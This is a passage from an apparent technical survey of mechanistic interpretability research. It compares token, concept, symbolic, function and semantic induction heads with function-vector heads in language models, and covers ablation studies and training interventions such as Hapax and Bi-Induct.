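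The same heads may not handle every abstract task either. Yang and colleagues also found the three stages in letter-string analogies and in verbal analogies based on synonyms or antonyms. Individual heads' scores correlated fairly well between the ABA task and the letter strings, but the correlations for verbal analogies were lower and sometimes negative. "Symbolic induction head" therefore describes a head's role in a given task, and heads identified in one task may not play that role in another.

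The symbolic induction heads overlap far more with function-vector heads than with standard induction heads. Yang and colleagues scored each head by how well its output restored the right answer in a prompt with shuffled answers, the usual measure of a function-vector head. This score had a correlation of 0.86 with the symbolic induction score. They conclude that symbolic induction heads and function-vector heads are essentially the same, and that a function vector can therefore result from induction over roles. In the ABA task, the "function" would be an instruction such as "repeat the first item".

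Some of this agreement follows from the method. Both scores come from patching heads at the last position of prompts for the same task, so any head that carries the rule should score high on both. The result shows that these heads supply the function vector for ABA and ABB, but not that the same heads supply it for translation or country-capital pairs.

More recent work supports the link. In *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Compositional Circuit*, Wessel traced the three stages in three model families and found that patches at the induction stage still worked between prompts with no tokens in common, which would be hard to explain if the heads passed on tokens. In another version of the study, *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, Wessel inserted function vectors into prompts without examples and raised accuracy to as much as 86%. The vectors largely replaced the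 induction stage, but the other stages were still needed.

### Copying a change to the answer

A head can also attend exactly where an induction head would and copy something other than a token. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (Ye, Jia and Ren, 2025) studied prompts such as "1+1=3, 2+2=5, 3+3=", where every answer is one too high and the model should respond with 7. They traced the mechanism in Gemma-2 (9B) using path patching, which follows an effect along one connection between components at a time.

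The circuit is structured much like the one in toy models. At each answer in the examples, previous-token heads attend to the "=" just before it, where the model has already computed the ordinary sum. These heads can therefore detect that the answer is 3 instead of the expected 2. At the final "=", function induction heads attend to the earlier answers, retrieve the discrepancy and write it to the residual stream. A third group of heads, in the last layers, appears to combine this with other information to determine the output.

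A literal induction head at the final "=" would attend to the same answers, since they followed earlier "=" signs, and would then promote 3 and 5. The function induction heads instead promote a change to the sum, with each head contributing a different part. When the ordinary answer is x, one head promotes x + 1, another promotes all digits greater than x, and others suppress x or x − 1. Ye and colleagues describe ordinary induction as the special case in which the head retrieves a constant, the token itself, rather than a function.

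Six of these heads are essential for off-by-one addition. With 16 examples, Gemma-2 solved 86% of the problems. When Ye and colleagues replaced the six heads' outputs with their outputs on ordinary addition, accuracy fell to 0% and the model gave the ordinary sum every time. Replacing the outputs of six random heads made little difference. The same six heads also contribute to other tasks with a shifted answer, including a simple cipher and multiple-choice questions in which the correct letter shifts by one.

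Function induction heads attend to the token after a literal match, as standard induction heads do, so attention on these prompts cannot distinguish the two. Selecting heads by prefix matching alone could therefore include some function induction heads, if they also respond to random tokens. A copying test would be more likely to exclude them. Ye and colleagues compare the structure of the two circuits. Their comparison supports the part of the 2022 hypothesis about a similar mechanism, but leaves open whether the heads are the same.

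In Llama-2-7b, Ye and colleagues found no overlap between the function induction heads, which are in layers 29 to 31, and the ten strongest function-vector heads, which are in layers 9 to 16. This is compatible with the apparently opposite finding by Yang and colleagues, who scored function vectors on their own task, because Ye and colleagues took their list from earlier work by Todd and colleagues that used different tasks. The function induction heads may also come so late because the model has to compute a sum before it can add one to it.

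The list of ten includes head 14.1, which Feucht and colleagues ranked as the strongest concept copier in the same model, and head 11.2, which they ranked as the third-strongest token copier. So at least one head that copies random tokens well is also among the strongest function-vector heads.

### Longer matches and related words

Akyürek and colleagues (2024) identified "n-gram heads", which match a run of several tokens instead of one. Olsson and colleagues had already included such longer matches in their account. N-gram heads match more strictly than a simple induction head and copy just as literally, so the match is longer but no more abstract.

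N-gram heads should mostly pass the random-token test, because a head that needs a longer match fails only at the first few positions of the second copy. Many are probably already listed as standard induction heads.

Semantic induction heads, by contrast, have little in common with the original circuit. In *Identifying Semantic Induction Heads to Understand In-Context Learning*, Ren, Guo and colleagues (2024) looked for heads that attend to one word and raise the logit of a related word. In a text about a nice pen for writing, such a head might attend to "pen" and raise the logit of "nice", which modifies it, or of "writing", which is what the pen is for. In InternLM2-1.8B, which has 384 heads, they examined three grammatical relations, such as verb and object, and seven semantic relations, such as "part of" and "used for".

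Their measure, the relation index, adapts the copying score. It considers only cases in which a head gives the first word of a related pair more than 2.2 times as much attention as any other token. From the head's OV circuit, Ren and colleagues compute a probability for each token that has already appeared in the text, subtract the mean and set negative values to zero. If q(t) is what remains for token t, and b is the second word of the pair, then:

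relation index = q(b) / Σₜ q(t)

This score measures the same thing as the copying score, but for the partner of the word the head attends to instead of the word itself. As printed, the formula applies the OV circuit to the vector at the current position, although a head writes information from the position it attends to. This may be a notation error, but the formula taken literally would measure something else.

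For subjects and objects, the highest indexes were close to 0.3, compared with less than 0.1 for arbitrary pairs of words. Between 5 and 15 heads stood out for each relation of meaning. Ren and colleagues had replaced the names of things in these texts with single letters, so the heads could not rely on general knowledge and must have used what the text said. An index of 0.3 is modest, since 70% of the boost went to other words in the text.

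Ren and colleagues plotted the heads' scores for literal copying next to their indexes for grammatical relations, so readers can compare the two by eye. They also found that semantic induction heads emerge after roughly 4 billion tokens of training, at about the same time as the ability to pick up patterns from examples. This timing is weak evidence, for the same reason as in the 2022 work.

### What "induction" still means

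N-gram heads perform induction in the sense of the toy models, but match a longer sequence. Concept heads can find their target in the same way, but copy a word's meaning. Function induction heads keep both the literal match and the two-part circuit, but repeat a relation between the expected answer and the actual one.

Yang and colleagues use "induction" more broadly, to mean any prediction of the next item from the transitions seen so far in the context. Under that definition, the items can be roles, and the match can depend on position. The term "semantic induction head" is broader still, because it requires no repetition. A head that attends to "pen" and promotes "writing" uses a relation in the text, but it doesn't search for an earlier case or predict that a pattern will continue. "Relation head" would be a clearer name, and the 2022 thesis would have to be broadened a lot for these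 heads to count as evidence for it.

The clearest numbers on whether the same heads do both token copying and abstract matching come from Feucht and colleagues and from Yang and colleagues. Both sets of results are evidence against the 2022 claim as a general rule. Some heads do both, but a researcher who selects heads by how well they copy random tokens will miss most of those that handle meanings and rules.

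| Type of head | What it matches | What it writes | How researchers identify it | Relation to standard induction heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token induction (Feucht and colleagues) | Identical tokens | The next token | Patching, by the effect on the next random token | Broadly the same heads; correlation of 0.63 with attention to the next token in Llama-2-7b |
| Concept induction (Feucht and colleagues) | Identical tokens, in the scoring prompts | The meaning of a whole word | Patching, by the effect on a word's second token | Few shared heads at the top; correlation with token copying negative in three models, absent in one |
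| Symbolic induction (Yang and colleagues) | Position within an example | The role of the missing item | Patching between ABA and ABB prompts | Correlation of 0.11 with prefix matching in Llama-3.1-70B |
| Function induction (Ye and colleagues) | The "=" sign | A change to the expected answer | Path patching back from the output | Similar circuit, with previous-token heads feeding a later head |
| N-gram (Akyürek and colleagues) | Several identical tokens in order | The next token | Use of longer matches in the context | Probably large overlap, because such heads should pass the random-token test |
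| Semantic induction (Ren and colleagues) | No repetition needed | A word related to the attended one | Relation index, from attention and the OV circuit | Visual comparison with copying scores |

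## How the label changes the result of an ablation

In 2025, two teams tested whether language models can still learn a task from examples without their induction heads, and they reached nearly opposite conclusions. Both chose the heads by prefix matching on repeated random tokens and replaced the heads' outputs with averages. One team concluded that induction heads are a fundamental mechanism of in-context learning. The other, Yin and Steinhardt, found that induction heads matter little in larger models if the strongest function-vector heads stay in place.

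### Removing the heads that match prefixes

Crosbie and Shutova (2025), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, tested Llama-3-8B, which has 1,024 heads, and InternLM2-20B, which has 2,304. They ranked the heads by prefix matching alone. In a footnote, they call the high-scoring heads "behavioural induction heads" because confirming a true induction head would require tracing the mechanism. About 3% of the heads in Llama-3-8B scored 0.3 or higher, and the highest score was 0.98.

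They removed the top 1% of heads (about 10 in Llama and 23 in InternLM2) and then the top 3% (about 31 and 69). As a control, they removed the same number of random heads from the same layers, to check whether losing any heads at that depth would do similar damage.

In their main tasks, the prompt contains labelled examples of an arbitrary pattern. In the repetition task, strings such as "X H X H" have the label "Foo" and random strings have the label "Bar". In one word-pair task, a fruit and an animal ("grape shark") make "Foo", while a piece of furniture and a profession ("couch soldier") make "Bar". The model then labels a new string or pair, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. The table shows accuracy with ten examples. Where a cell has two figures, the first is for 1% of heads and the second for 3%.

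| Model and task | Intact | Induction heads removed | Induction pattern blocked | Random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, repetition | 91.3% | 59.7% / 51.5% | 65.3% / 58.7% | 85.9% / 79.7% |
| Llama-3-8B, word pairs | 99.4% | 96.2% / 69.4% | 97.3% / 82.2% | 99.3% / 98.3% |
| InternLM2-20B, repetition | 88.1% | 73.4% / 72.5% | 72.1% / 61.2% | 86.9% / 84.1% |
| InternLM2-20B, word pairs | 95.6% | 90.0% / 89.1% | 88.2% / 83.3% | 94.6% / 96.3% |

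In Llama, removing ten induction heads lowers performance on repetition by almost 32 points, while removing ten random heads lowers it by about 5. The result also depends on how many heads are counted as induction heads. On word pairs with ten examples, removing the top 1% of heads has little effect, but removing the top 3% lowers performance by 30 points.

Crosbie and Shutova also used standard language tasks and measured how much the model gains from ten examples compared with none. When Llama classified sentences as subjective or not, removing the top 1% of induction heads cut this gain by 63.8%, against 11.8% for random heads. In sentiment classification the gain fell by 113%, so the model did worse with the examples than without them. Only hate-speech detection showed no clear difference between removing induction heads and removing random ones.

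Other ablations that don't control for function-vector heads give similar results. Doan and colleagues found that removing more than three of the top prefix-matching heads effectively stopped Llama-3.1-8B from detecting letter patterns. They also warn that removing these heads easily breaks the model, so part of the loss could be general damage. This objection applies less to Crosbie and Shutova's results, because in nearly all their language tasks ablation reduced accuracy more with ten examples than with none.

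### Blocking one attention pattern

Removing a head removes everything it does, not just induction. To test induction more directly, Crosbie and Shutova used attention knockout, which blocks a head from attending to chosen positions but leaves the rest of the head working. They set the attention score for each blocked pair of positions to minus infinity, which makes its weight zero after normalisation.

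The ablation stopped each token from attending to positions that directly followed an earlier token of the same category. In the word-pair task, a fruit could no longer attend to the animals that had followed earlier fruits, and a colon could no longer attend to the labels that had followed earlier colons. In the letter tasks, the ablation blocked this pattern only for labels, colons and line breaks.

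In Llama, blocking the pattern usually did almost as much damage as removing the heads. The largest gap was on word pairs with 3% of heads ablated, where blocking lowered accuracy by 17 points and removal lowered it by 30. In InternLM2, blocking was often worse than removal. On repetition, accuracy fell to 61.2% with blocking and 72.5% with removal. Crosbie and Shutova take these results as a sign that the heads depend on the pattern.

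The InternLM2 result may simply be an artefact of how the heads were ablated. A blocked head's attention weights must still sum to one, so its attention moves to other positions and the head may write something misleading, whereas an average output is closer to neutral. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025), a study of models trained to copy more, avoids such artefacts by zeroing the heads' outputs and leaving their attention unchanged.

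The knockout also tests a broader function than copying. A head that contributes to the answer at the final colon has to get information from the earlier labels, whatever it then does with that information. The knockout would therefore also disable the function induction heads of Ye and colleagues, which attend to earlier answers without copying them. It shows that the top prefix-matching heads need to read what followed similar tokens, but not whether they copy it. Blocking the same positions in random heads would have been a useful control, but the main comparison is with random heads removed entirely.

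### Scoring function-vector heads

Yin and Steinhardt suggested that earlier researchers had credited induction heads with ablation effects that came from function-vector heads on the same list. To separate the two roles, they scored every head for both in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters: seven Pythia models, four GPT-2 models and Llama 2.

The function-vector score measures whether a head's usual output can rescue a prompt with useless examples. The researcher first records the head's average output on proper prompts for a task, each with ten examples. Next, the researcher shuffles the answers among the examples, so that they no longer demonstrate the task, and runs the model again with the head's output replaced by that average. The score is the improvement in the model's output for the right answer:

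FV score = average of [f(p̃ with the head's output set to h̄) − f(p̃)]

Here p̃ is a prompt with shuffled answers, h̄ is the head's average output on unshuffled prompts for the same task, and f is the model's output for the correct answer. Suppose the examples pair "hot" with "small" and "big" with "cold", and the query is "fast". If the model gives "slow" a probability of 2%, and 5% when given the head's average output from unshuffled antonym prompts, the head scores 0.03 on that prompt. Yin and Steinhardt averaged this score over 37 tasks with 100 prompts each.

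This induction score measures prefix matching but not copying, and is averaged over 1,000 random sequences. The induction label is therefore based on where a head attends in meaningless text, while the function-vector label is based on how much the head's output helps in few-shot tasks.

Yin and Steinhardt took the top 2% of heads on each score. In seven of the 12 models, no head was on both lists, and in the other five the overlap was between 5% and 15%. Zero overlap is less informative in the smaller models. Four of the 12 have at most 144 heads, so each list contains at most three heads, and two lists that short would rarely overlap by chance.

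Induction scores and function-vector scores are still related. In most models, the top heads by either score are at around the 90th to 95th percentile on the other. In a model with 1,024 heads, that is a rank of roughly 50th to 100th, so removing the top 10% by one score will also remove many of the top heads by the other.

The correlation can also distort a control group. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026), which follows Crosbie and Shutova's ablation method, draws its random heads only from outside the top 300 by induction score. In a model of this size, this rule would keep most function-vector heads out of the control group while allowing them into the induction group. That would widen the difference between the groups for a reason that may have little to do with induction.

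### Ablation with and without exclusion

Yin and Steinhardt removed between 1% and 20% of the heads in each model and measured accuracy on 19 few-shot tasks that they had not used to score the heads. In the basic version of the experiment, they removed heads in order of their function-vector or induction score. Removing function-vector heads reduced accuracy the most, particularly in larger models, but removing induction heads also reduced it more than removing random heads. As they removed more heads, the accuracy curves for the two kinds of head converged, and the two sets of removed heads overlapped more.

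The second version adds a rule called exclusion. Ablations of induction heads skip any head in the top 2% by function-vector (FV) score, and ablations of FV heads skip any head in the top 2% by induction score. With this rule, removing FV heads still seriously damaged few-shot learning. Removing induction heads now had little effect, and in models above a billion parameters it did about as little harm as removing random heads. In the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, removing either kind of head had similar effects. The version published at ICML in July 2025 keeps this conclusion, stating that few-shot learning is "driven primarily by FV heads, especially in larger models".

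If Yin and Steinhardt are right, the plain ablation is confounded. A few heads act as both induction heads and function-vector heads, and only the second role matters for few-shot tasks, so a list of heads chosen for induction also includes some function-vector heads. The result for function-vector heads supports this reading, because they remain important even when those that rank highest for induction are excluded.

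However, the two exclusions use different criteria. The top induction heads are skipped because of their attention on random text, whereas the top function-vector heads are skipped because their outputs improve few-shot answers, which is close to what the ablation measures. It is not very surprising that the remaining heads are less helpful after the most helpful ones have been removed. Scoring and testing on separate tasks prevents a head from qualifying through one particular task, but both sets of tasks still consist of few-shot prompts.

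The effect of excluding function-vector heads from the ablation depends on how induction heads are defined. Under the behavioural definition, the plain ablation measures what induction heads contribute, and the ablation with exclusion measures what they contribute without their most versatile members. Under the broad definition, the ablation with exclusion is nearly circular. A head that completes abstract patterns should help a model recover a task from its examples, and so should score well as a function-vector head. The symbolic induction heads that Yang and colleagues found are largely the same heads as the function-vector heads for their task. If an ablation spared such heads and had little effect, that result would not count against the broad version of the 2022 thesis.

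On the mechanistic definition, neither study settles the matter, since neither traced the circuit in the heads it removed.

Exclusion also cannot explain all of the disagreement with Crosbie and Shutova. In the seven models with no overlap, the plain and exclusive versions remove the same induction heads up to the top 2%, yet Crosbie and Shutova saw large drops after removing only 1%. Llama-3-8B was not among Yin and Steinhardt's 12 models, so its top ten induction heads could include strong function-vector heads, but the difference in tasks may matter just as much. In Crosbie and Shutova's tasks, the correct label always appears among the examples, so a head could copy it. Many of Yin and Steinhardt's tasks, such as giving antonyms, require an answer that is not in the examples. Running the "Foo" and "Bar" tasks with exclusion would not be difficult and would show which difference matters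 more.

### Exclusive ablations in grown and looped models

The result of an exclusive ablation also varies with how the model's layers were built. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) compared three models trained on the same 100 billion tokens. The first was an ordinary model with 36 layers and 3 billion parameters. The second grew from four layers to 36 by repeatedly copying a block of four layers from its middle, and the copies then trained separately. The third was a looped model, which applies one block of eight layers twice, so its 28 distinct layers give it a depth of 36.

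Kapl and colleagues followed Yin and Steinhardt's procedure, including exclusion, so the induction heads they removed were outside the top 2% for function vectors. In all three models, removing function-vector heads hurt few-shot performance more than removing induction heads did. But when they removed larger shares of heads, removing induction heads hurt the grown and looped models more than the ordinary one. The contribution of these induction heads cannot come from the overlap that concerned Yin and Steinhardt, because the procedure excluded the top function-vector heads.

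The way the grown model was built may explain the difference. Its 12 strongest induction heads descend from four heads in the original four-layer network, and ten of the 12 come from two heads that already matched prefixes well before the first copying step. Growth seems to spread early induction heads through the network, which may lead later layers to rely on them. But each kind of training was run only once, so some of the difference could be due to chance.

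Yin and Steinhardt found that removing function-vector heads hardly affects the token-loss difference in models where removing induction heads does. Results from Kapl and colleagues help to explain this. They removed 9% of the heads and plotted the increase in loss at each position in a text. Removing function-vector heads raised the loss early on, and the increase then levelled off. When they removed induction heads, the increase grew as the text went on. The token-loss difference subtracts late loss from early loss, which cancels most of a constant increase, so it can make function-vector heads look unimportant when they are helping throughout. In the ordinary model, function-vector heads remained more important than induction heads even for later tokens.

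### Function-vector heads that work against the answer

The function-vector label also has problems. Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, examined heads that respond to the labels in a prompt's examples and found that some of them push the model away from the right answer. Each prompt contains four pairs of digits, labelled A or B by a hidden rule, and then a fifth pair for the model to label. One such rule is to label a pair A if its digits add up to more than 7. Wang tested two families of rules in three Pythia models, for a total of six settings.

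Wang calls the heads that support the correct label writers and the heads that suppress it cancellers. Across the six settings, 54 heads qualified as writers and 27 as cancellers, counting a head twice if it qualified in both tasks. Zeroing the cancellers' outputs improved accuracy in every setting, by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points. In Pythia-410M, accuracy rose from 54.6% to 61.4% on one family of rules. Even 61.4% is poor for a task with two possible answers, so the finding may not carry over to models that do such tasks well.

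In the same setting, removing the writer heads lowered the log-probability of the right label relative to the wrong one by 0.25 nats, and removing the canceller heads raised it by 0.29. Removing both groups barely changed it, so a researcher who tested them together as "function-vector heads" would have concluded that they do nothing.

Yin and Steinhardt's lists probably contain few such cancellers, because their score favours heads that raise the right answer. But a head's role can change with the task. One group of heads that Wang identified as cancellers on a rule task supported the correct answer on an antonym task, so a score averaged over many tasks could classify those heads either way.

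Opposing effects could also cancel out in Yin and Steinhardt's ablation, because their list of induction heads was not screened with a copying test and may include anti-copying heads. Removing a copying head and an anti-copying head together might leave accuracy unchanged even though each one matters. Removing the listed heads had an effect similar to removing random heads, which is therefore good evidence that the group has little net effect, but weaker evidence that its members do nothing for few-shot learning. Adding the copying test and removing the two kinds of head separately would show whether each kind contributes.

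### Two conjectures about the overlap

Yin and Steinhardt offer two conjectures about why the same heads tend to score fairly high as both induction heads and function-vector heads. They base these partly on eight training checkpoints from each of the seven Pythia models. Induction heads appear at around step 1,000 of 143,000, after about 2 billion tokens. Function-vector heads appear at around step 16,000, after about 34 billion tokens, and their scores keep rising until the end of training. Many of the heads that end up as strong function-vector heads had high induction scores early on, which fell as their function-vector scores rose.

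The first conjecture is that induction heads are an early version of function-vector heads. A model first learns to copy, and some of its copying heads later switch to a more useful mechanism. This would explain the order in which the two kinds appear, and why the remaining induction heads contribute little to few-shot accuracy in large finished models. It also fits the fact that few-shot accuracy begins to rise when induction heads form, long before function-vector heads are strong. Yin and Steinhardt found no induction head at the end of training that had earlier been a strong function-vector head.

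That last point is weaker than it sounds. Function-vector scores are low everywhere during the first tenth of training, when most induction heads form, so no head could have changed from a function-vector head to an induction head in that period. Yin and Steinhardt also acknowledge that some function-vector heads had low induction scores throughout training, so at least some do not need to begin as induction heads. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) reports that a model trained to copy less still developed function-vector heads. Strong copying may help a model develop them, but it does not appear to be required.

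The second conjecture is that function-vector heads combine induction with another mechanism. A head that seems to switch roles would have added a role while keeping induction, and its induction score would fall because its attention now serves several purposes. This would explain the correlation. Plausible examples include head 11.2 in Llama-2-7b, a strong function-vector head that Feucht and colleagues also ranked high for token copying.

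Yin and Steinhardt regard their exclusive ablation as a serious problem for the view that function-vector heads work by combining induction with something else. If that view were right, function-vector heads that do little induction should matter less, yet removing them does substantial harm. But the ablation excludes only the top 2% of heads by induction score. A head at the 95th percentile still counts as a function-vector head without induction, and many function-vector heads score around there. Such a head may do very little induction, since only about 3% of the heads in Llama-3-8B give even 0.3 of their attention to the right target, but it may also do enough to matter. The ablation would be a better test if it excluded heads by an absolute score instead of a rank.

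Both conjectures predict that a head's induction score falls as its function-vector score rises, so we can't use the training curves to tell them apart. The first seems more likely for heads whose induction scores fall close to zero, and the second for heads like 11.2 that still copy well in the finished model. There is no obvious reason one account should cover every head. Yin and Steinhardt present the first as speculation, and a summary for general readers on the ICML website says only that induction heads "may be a stepping stone".

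### The label depends on when the researcher applies it

Whichever conjecture is right, a head that qualifies as an induction head at training step 1,000 may not qualify at step 143,000. In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu (2026) measured how common this is in three models, each with about a billion active parameters, at ten points in training. Xu counts a head as part of the induction circuit if it gives the correct target more than 50 times as much attention as a baseline for other positions.

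About two thirds of the heads in the final circuit already qualified within the first 0.3% to 2% of training, but many other heads that qualified early later dropped out. Xu compared the early and final circuits with the Jaccard index, the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in either, and got only 0.29 to 0.33. The index is lower than two thirds because it also counts the heads that dropped out. For example, if 15 heads qualify early and 9 at the end, with 6 in both groups, the early set contains two thirds of the final one, but the index is 6/18, or 0.33.

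Xu also removed groups of heads that had lost the induction label. Some had become attention sinks, which attend mostly to the first token, and the model no longer needed them for induction. Others had become duplicate-token heads, and removing these still did damage. Xu's explanation is that duplicate-token heads find the earlier occurrence of a token, which is one step of induction. An ablation that removes only the heads with the induction label at the end of training would miss the duplicate-token heads and so underestimate how much the model relies on induction.

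Such turnover may be less common in very small models. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) followed several induction heads in a model with 14 million parameters and found that they kept copying throughout training, even when the researchers changed the training data to strengthen or weaken them. If labels become less stable as models grow, results from small models will understate how much the choice of checkpoint matters.

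Crosbie and Shutova, like Yin and Steinhardt, removed heads only from finished models. Barez and colleagues point out that such an experiment shows that a behaviour depends on a head at that checkpoint, but not that the ability developed because the induction circuit formed. For example, few-shot accuracy could have depended on induction heads at step 2,000 and on function-vector heads by the end of training. Yin and Steinhardt suggest removing induction heads during training to see whether function-vector heads still form.

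## Training models to copy more or less

If literal copying drives in-context learning, how much a model learns from its prompt should rise and fall with how much it learns to copy. Three recent studies test this by changing how models train. They compare whole models, so their main results do not depend on which heads a researcher selects from a trained model.

Yin and Steinhardt proposed removing induction heads during training, but this is difficult. In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues reset the weights of any head whose prefix-matching score passed 0.3. Their 160-million-parameter model then developed about three times as many induction heads as a model they did not alter. They also added a penalty for prefix matching to the training loss. The scores fell, but the model still learned to copy random tokens by attending one position past the usual target,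 where a previous-token head had presumably stored a record of the token to be copied. So a model can copy without the high prefix-matching scores that define an induction head in most studies. A model tends to find some way to copy as long as copying lowers the loss, so the researchers decided to change what the loss rewards instead.

### Tracing induction heads to their training data

In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan looked for the training examples that build induction heads. They used influence functions, a statistical method for estimating how a model would change if one training example counted slightly more. The influence of an example z on a head is:

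I(z) = −∇fᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z)

The function f measures how strongly the head raises the logit of the correct token on repeated random sequences. L(z) is the loss on the example, and ∇ is the gradient, the direction of change in the head's weights that raises a quantity fastest. H describes how sharply the loss curves around the current weights. Roughly, an example scores high if training on it would make the head a better copier.

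Chen, Luo and Pan applied this to four Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters. For the smallest, they scored all 1,024,000 examples used to train it between steps 1,000 and 1,999, when its strongest induction head forms. They then retrained the model, either ignoring the 100,000 most influential examples or using them an extra time. The head formed later when they ignored these examples and earlier when they repeated them. Doing the same with random examples had no such effect. Many of the influential examples are full of repetition, such as XML files, LaTeX source and a meaningless string that repeats "Aczg".

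The selected examples had a weaker effect on induction heads when f measured only the head's attention, probably because an example can sharpen a head's attention without training it to copy the token it attends to. This is another reason to keep the copying half of the behavioural definition.

However, no small group of examples is essential for an induction head to form. Head scores eventually reached similar levels whether the researchers removed the influential examples or repeated them. The scores also rose noticeably when the researchers excluded 95% of the examples in a training window. The influential examples seem to affect when an induction head forms more than whether it forms.

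In-context learning rose and fell with the induction scores in these experiments, and Chen, Luo and Pan call this direct causal evidence that the two are linked. But they ran no few-shot tasks, and measured in-context learning only by comparing the loss at the 500th token with the average over the first 50. A model that copies better will have a lower loss late in a text, where there is more to copy, whether or not it can learn a task from examples. Ignoring a training example also removes its effect on every other part of the model, and Chen, Luo and Pan accept that hidden common causes remain possible.

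### Withholding the reward for copying

Şahin and colleagues tested few-shot tasks as well as token loss. Their training method, Hapax, is named after the linguists' term for a word that occurs only once in a text. The model still reads every token, but a prediction doesn't count towards the loss if the next token has already come right after the current one earlier in the context. In "The cat sat on the mat. The cat sat", the prediction of the second "The" counts, but those of the second "cat" and "sat" do not, because an induction head could have made them.

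The researchers trained a standard model and a Hapax model, each with a billion parameters and 128 heads, on the same 41.7 billion tokens. Hapax left out 31.7% of the predictions. A stricter version, which also treated similar tokens as matches (such as "National" with and without a leading space), left out 52.5%.

Hapax sharply reduced copying, as measured by accuracy on repeated random tokens. At the end of training, accuracy was 66% lower than with standard training, and 89% lower with the stricter version of Hapax. Having fewer predictions to learn from does not explain the drop. After 5,000 steps, accuracy was 93.7% for the standard model, 93.5% for a model that ignored the same number of predictions as Hapax but chose them at random, and 13.3% for the Hapax model. Twelve heads in the standard model reached a prefix-matching score above 0.8 at some point in training, compared with one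 in the Hapax model.

The few-shot results depend on whether the answer appears in the prompt. Following Todd and colleagues, the researchers separate extractive tasks, such as picking the first of three words, from abstractive ones, such as continuing "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt" with "Cairo". Some abstractive tasks have so few possible labels that the right answer can appear among the examples by chance, so the researchers ran the 34 abstractive tasks a second time, excluding examples with that answer.

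| Accuracy with five examples | Standard | Hapax | Stricter Hapax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking the first of three words (extractive) | 94.9% | 19.1% | 30.7% |
| All 34 abstractive tasks | 20.6% | 19.5% | 10.9% |
| The same tasks, with the answer kept out of the examples | 15.1% | 22.1% | 12.8% |
| Antonyms, synonyms, plurals and past tenses | 30.3% | 39.8% | 18.3% |
| Translating words into English | 4.3% | 6.1% | 7.9% |

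Hapax did badly on extractive tasks, as expected, but roughly matched the standard model on abstractive ones. When the examples did not contain the answer, it did better on 26 of the 28 tasks where the two models differed significantly. Accuracy began to rise at about the same point in training in both models. Concept heads and function-vector heads still formed in the Hapax model. Two more pairs of runs with different random seeds and a pair of models with 2.8 billion parameters gave similar results.

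The figure of 26 out of 28 probably overstates the case for Hapax, because the method not only removes the reward for copying but also rewards the model for avoiding it. If "sat" has already followed "cat", a prediction made after a later "cat" counts toward the loss only when the next token is not "sat". The model can therefore lower its loss by finding what came next last time and making it *less* likely. It seems to have learned to do this, since six of the ten heads with the highest prefix-matching scores push down the correct token in the Hapax model, compared with two in the standard one.

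A model that avoids repetition has an advantage when the answer is never among the examples. The clearest case is sentiment classification, where the answer is either positive or negative. If the right label is excluded, all five examples carry the wrong one, so avoiding that label is a good strategy. The larger Hapax model got 86.7% right under these conditions but only 28.8% on ordinary prompts, which is worse than guessing, so it would be odd to call this better in-context learning.

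Grammar, word meaning and translation tasks give a fairer comparison because their answers almost never appear among the examples. In the billion-parameter models, eight of the twelve tasks showed a significant difference, and Hapax was ahead on all eight. Some of that lead could also come from not copying wrong answers, but a model probably couldn't do this well if abstractive learning depended on strong literal copying.

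The token-loss difference, by contrast, followed copying closely. It jumped early in standard training, as Olsson and colleagues had found in 2022, but never jumped with Hapax. When Şahin and colleagues counted only positions that copying could not predict, the jump disappeared from the standard model too, and the two models no longer differed significantly. In the runs with new seeds, the standard model's token-loss difference peaked at step 1,600, while accuracy on abstractive tasks, with the answers excluded, stayed below 3% until step 3,000.

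This considerably weakens the 2022 argument from timing, because the jump that coincided with the appearance of induction heads was mostly in copying, and the ability to learn abstractive tasks came later. It also makes Chen, Luo and Pan's result much less surprising than their conclusion suggests, since they showed that examples that help a model to copy also improve its score on a measure that mostly tracks copying.

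### What Hapax leaves untouched

The Hapax result bears most directly on the behavioural definition, because abstractive learning developed even though heads that score high on both prefix matching and copying became rare. The result does not show that such heads contribute nothing to a normally trained model, which may use them because they are available. Copying also did not disappear completely, since the Hapax model still reached about a third of the standard model's accuracy on random tokens.

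The result is less clear for the mechanistic definition. The matching half of the circuit can survive under Hapax, since a head needs it to find the token it suppresses. Some prefix matching may also arise in later heads without any reward for copying, as a by-product of previous-token heads, which are useful for other reasons, such as joining the pieces of a word. When the researchers inserted the output of an early layer that contained previous-token heads into a model with random weights, the highest prefix-matching score rose from 0.076 to 0.122. Two of the Hapax model's three strongest prefix-matching heads were among the heads that responded.

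Someone who holds the broad definition could reply that Hapax leaves out only exact repeats, so a model is still rewarded for completing "Egypt" with "Cairo" by analogy with earlier pairs. On this view, Hapax never discouraged induction heads in the broad sense, and the heads that solve the abstractive tasks might be exactly the ones Olsson and colleagues had in mind.

The stricter version comes closer to testing this because it also withholds the reward for some approximate matches. Its average accuracy on abstractive tasks was about half the standard model's, but this result is hard to use for or against the broad claim. The drop could support the broad definition, or it could have occurred because more than half of the predictions no longer counted in training. The researchers did not train a model that ignored as many predictions at random, which would have helped separate these explanations.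 Translation, one of the original examples of fuzzy matching, improved from 4.3% to 7.9%. The similarity rule also compares token embeddings, so it probably misses many words that match in meaning but not in form.

The reply also weakens the 2022 evidence, because if the heads that matter for in-context learning need not copy random tokens, much of that evidence was about other heads.

### Adding copies to the training data

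In *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, Sabry and Belz trained models on extra examples of copying. Their method, Bi-Induct, mixes short snippets into ordinary text. Each snippet consists of 20 random tokens, a space and the same 20 tokens. At the start of training, a snippet comes before about half of the texts, and this share falls steadily to zero by the end. A second version repeats the tokens in reverse order, and a third chooses between the two orders at random with equal probability.

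Sabry and Belz trained models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters. They used the same amount of training computation for all models of the same size, so the snippets replaced some natural text. In the two smaller sizes, induction heads appeared two to three layers earlier in the network with Bi-Induct than with natural text alone. The backward snippets did not produce backward-copying heads at any size.

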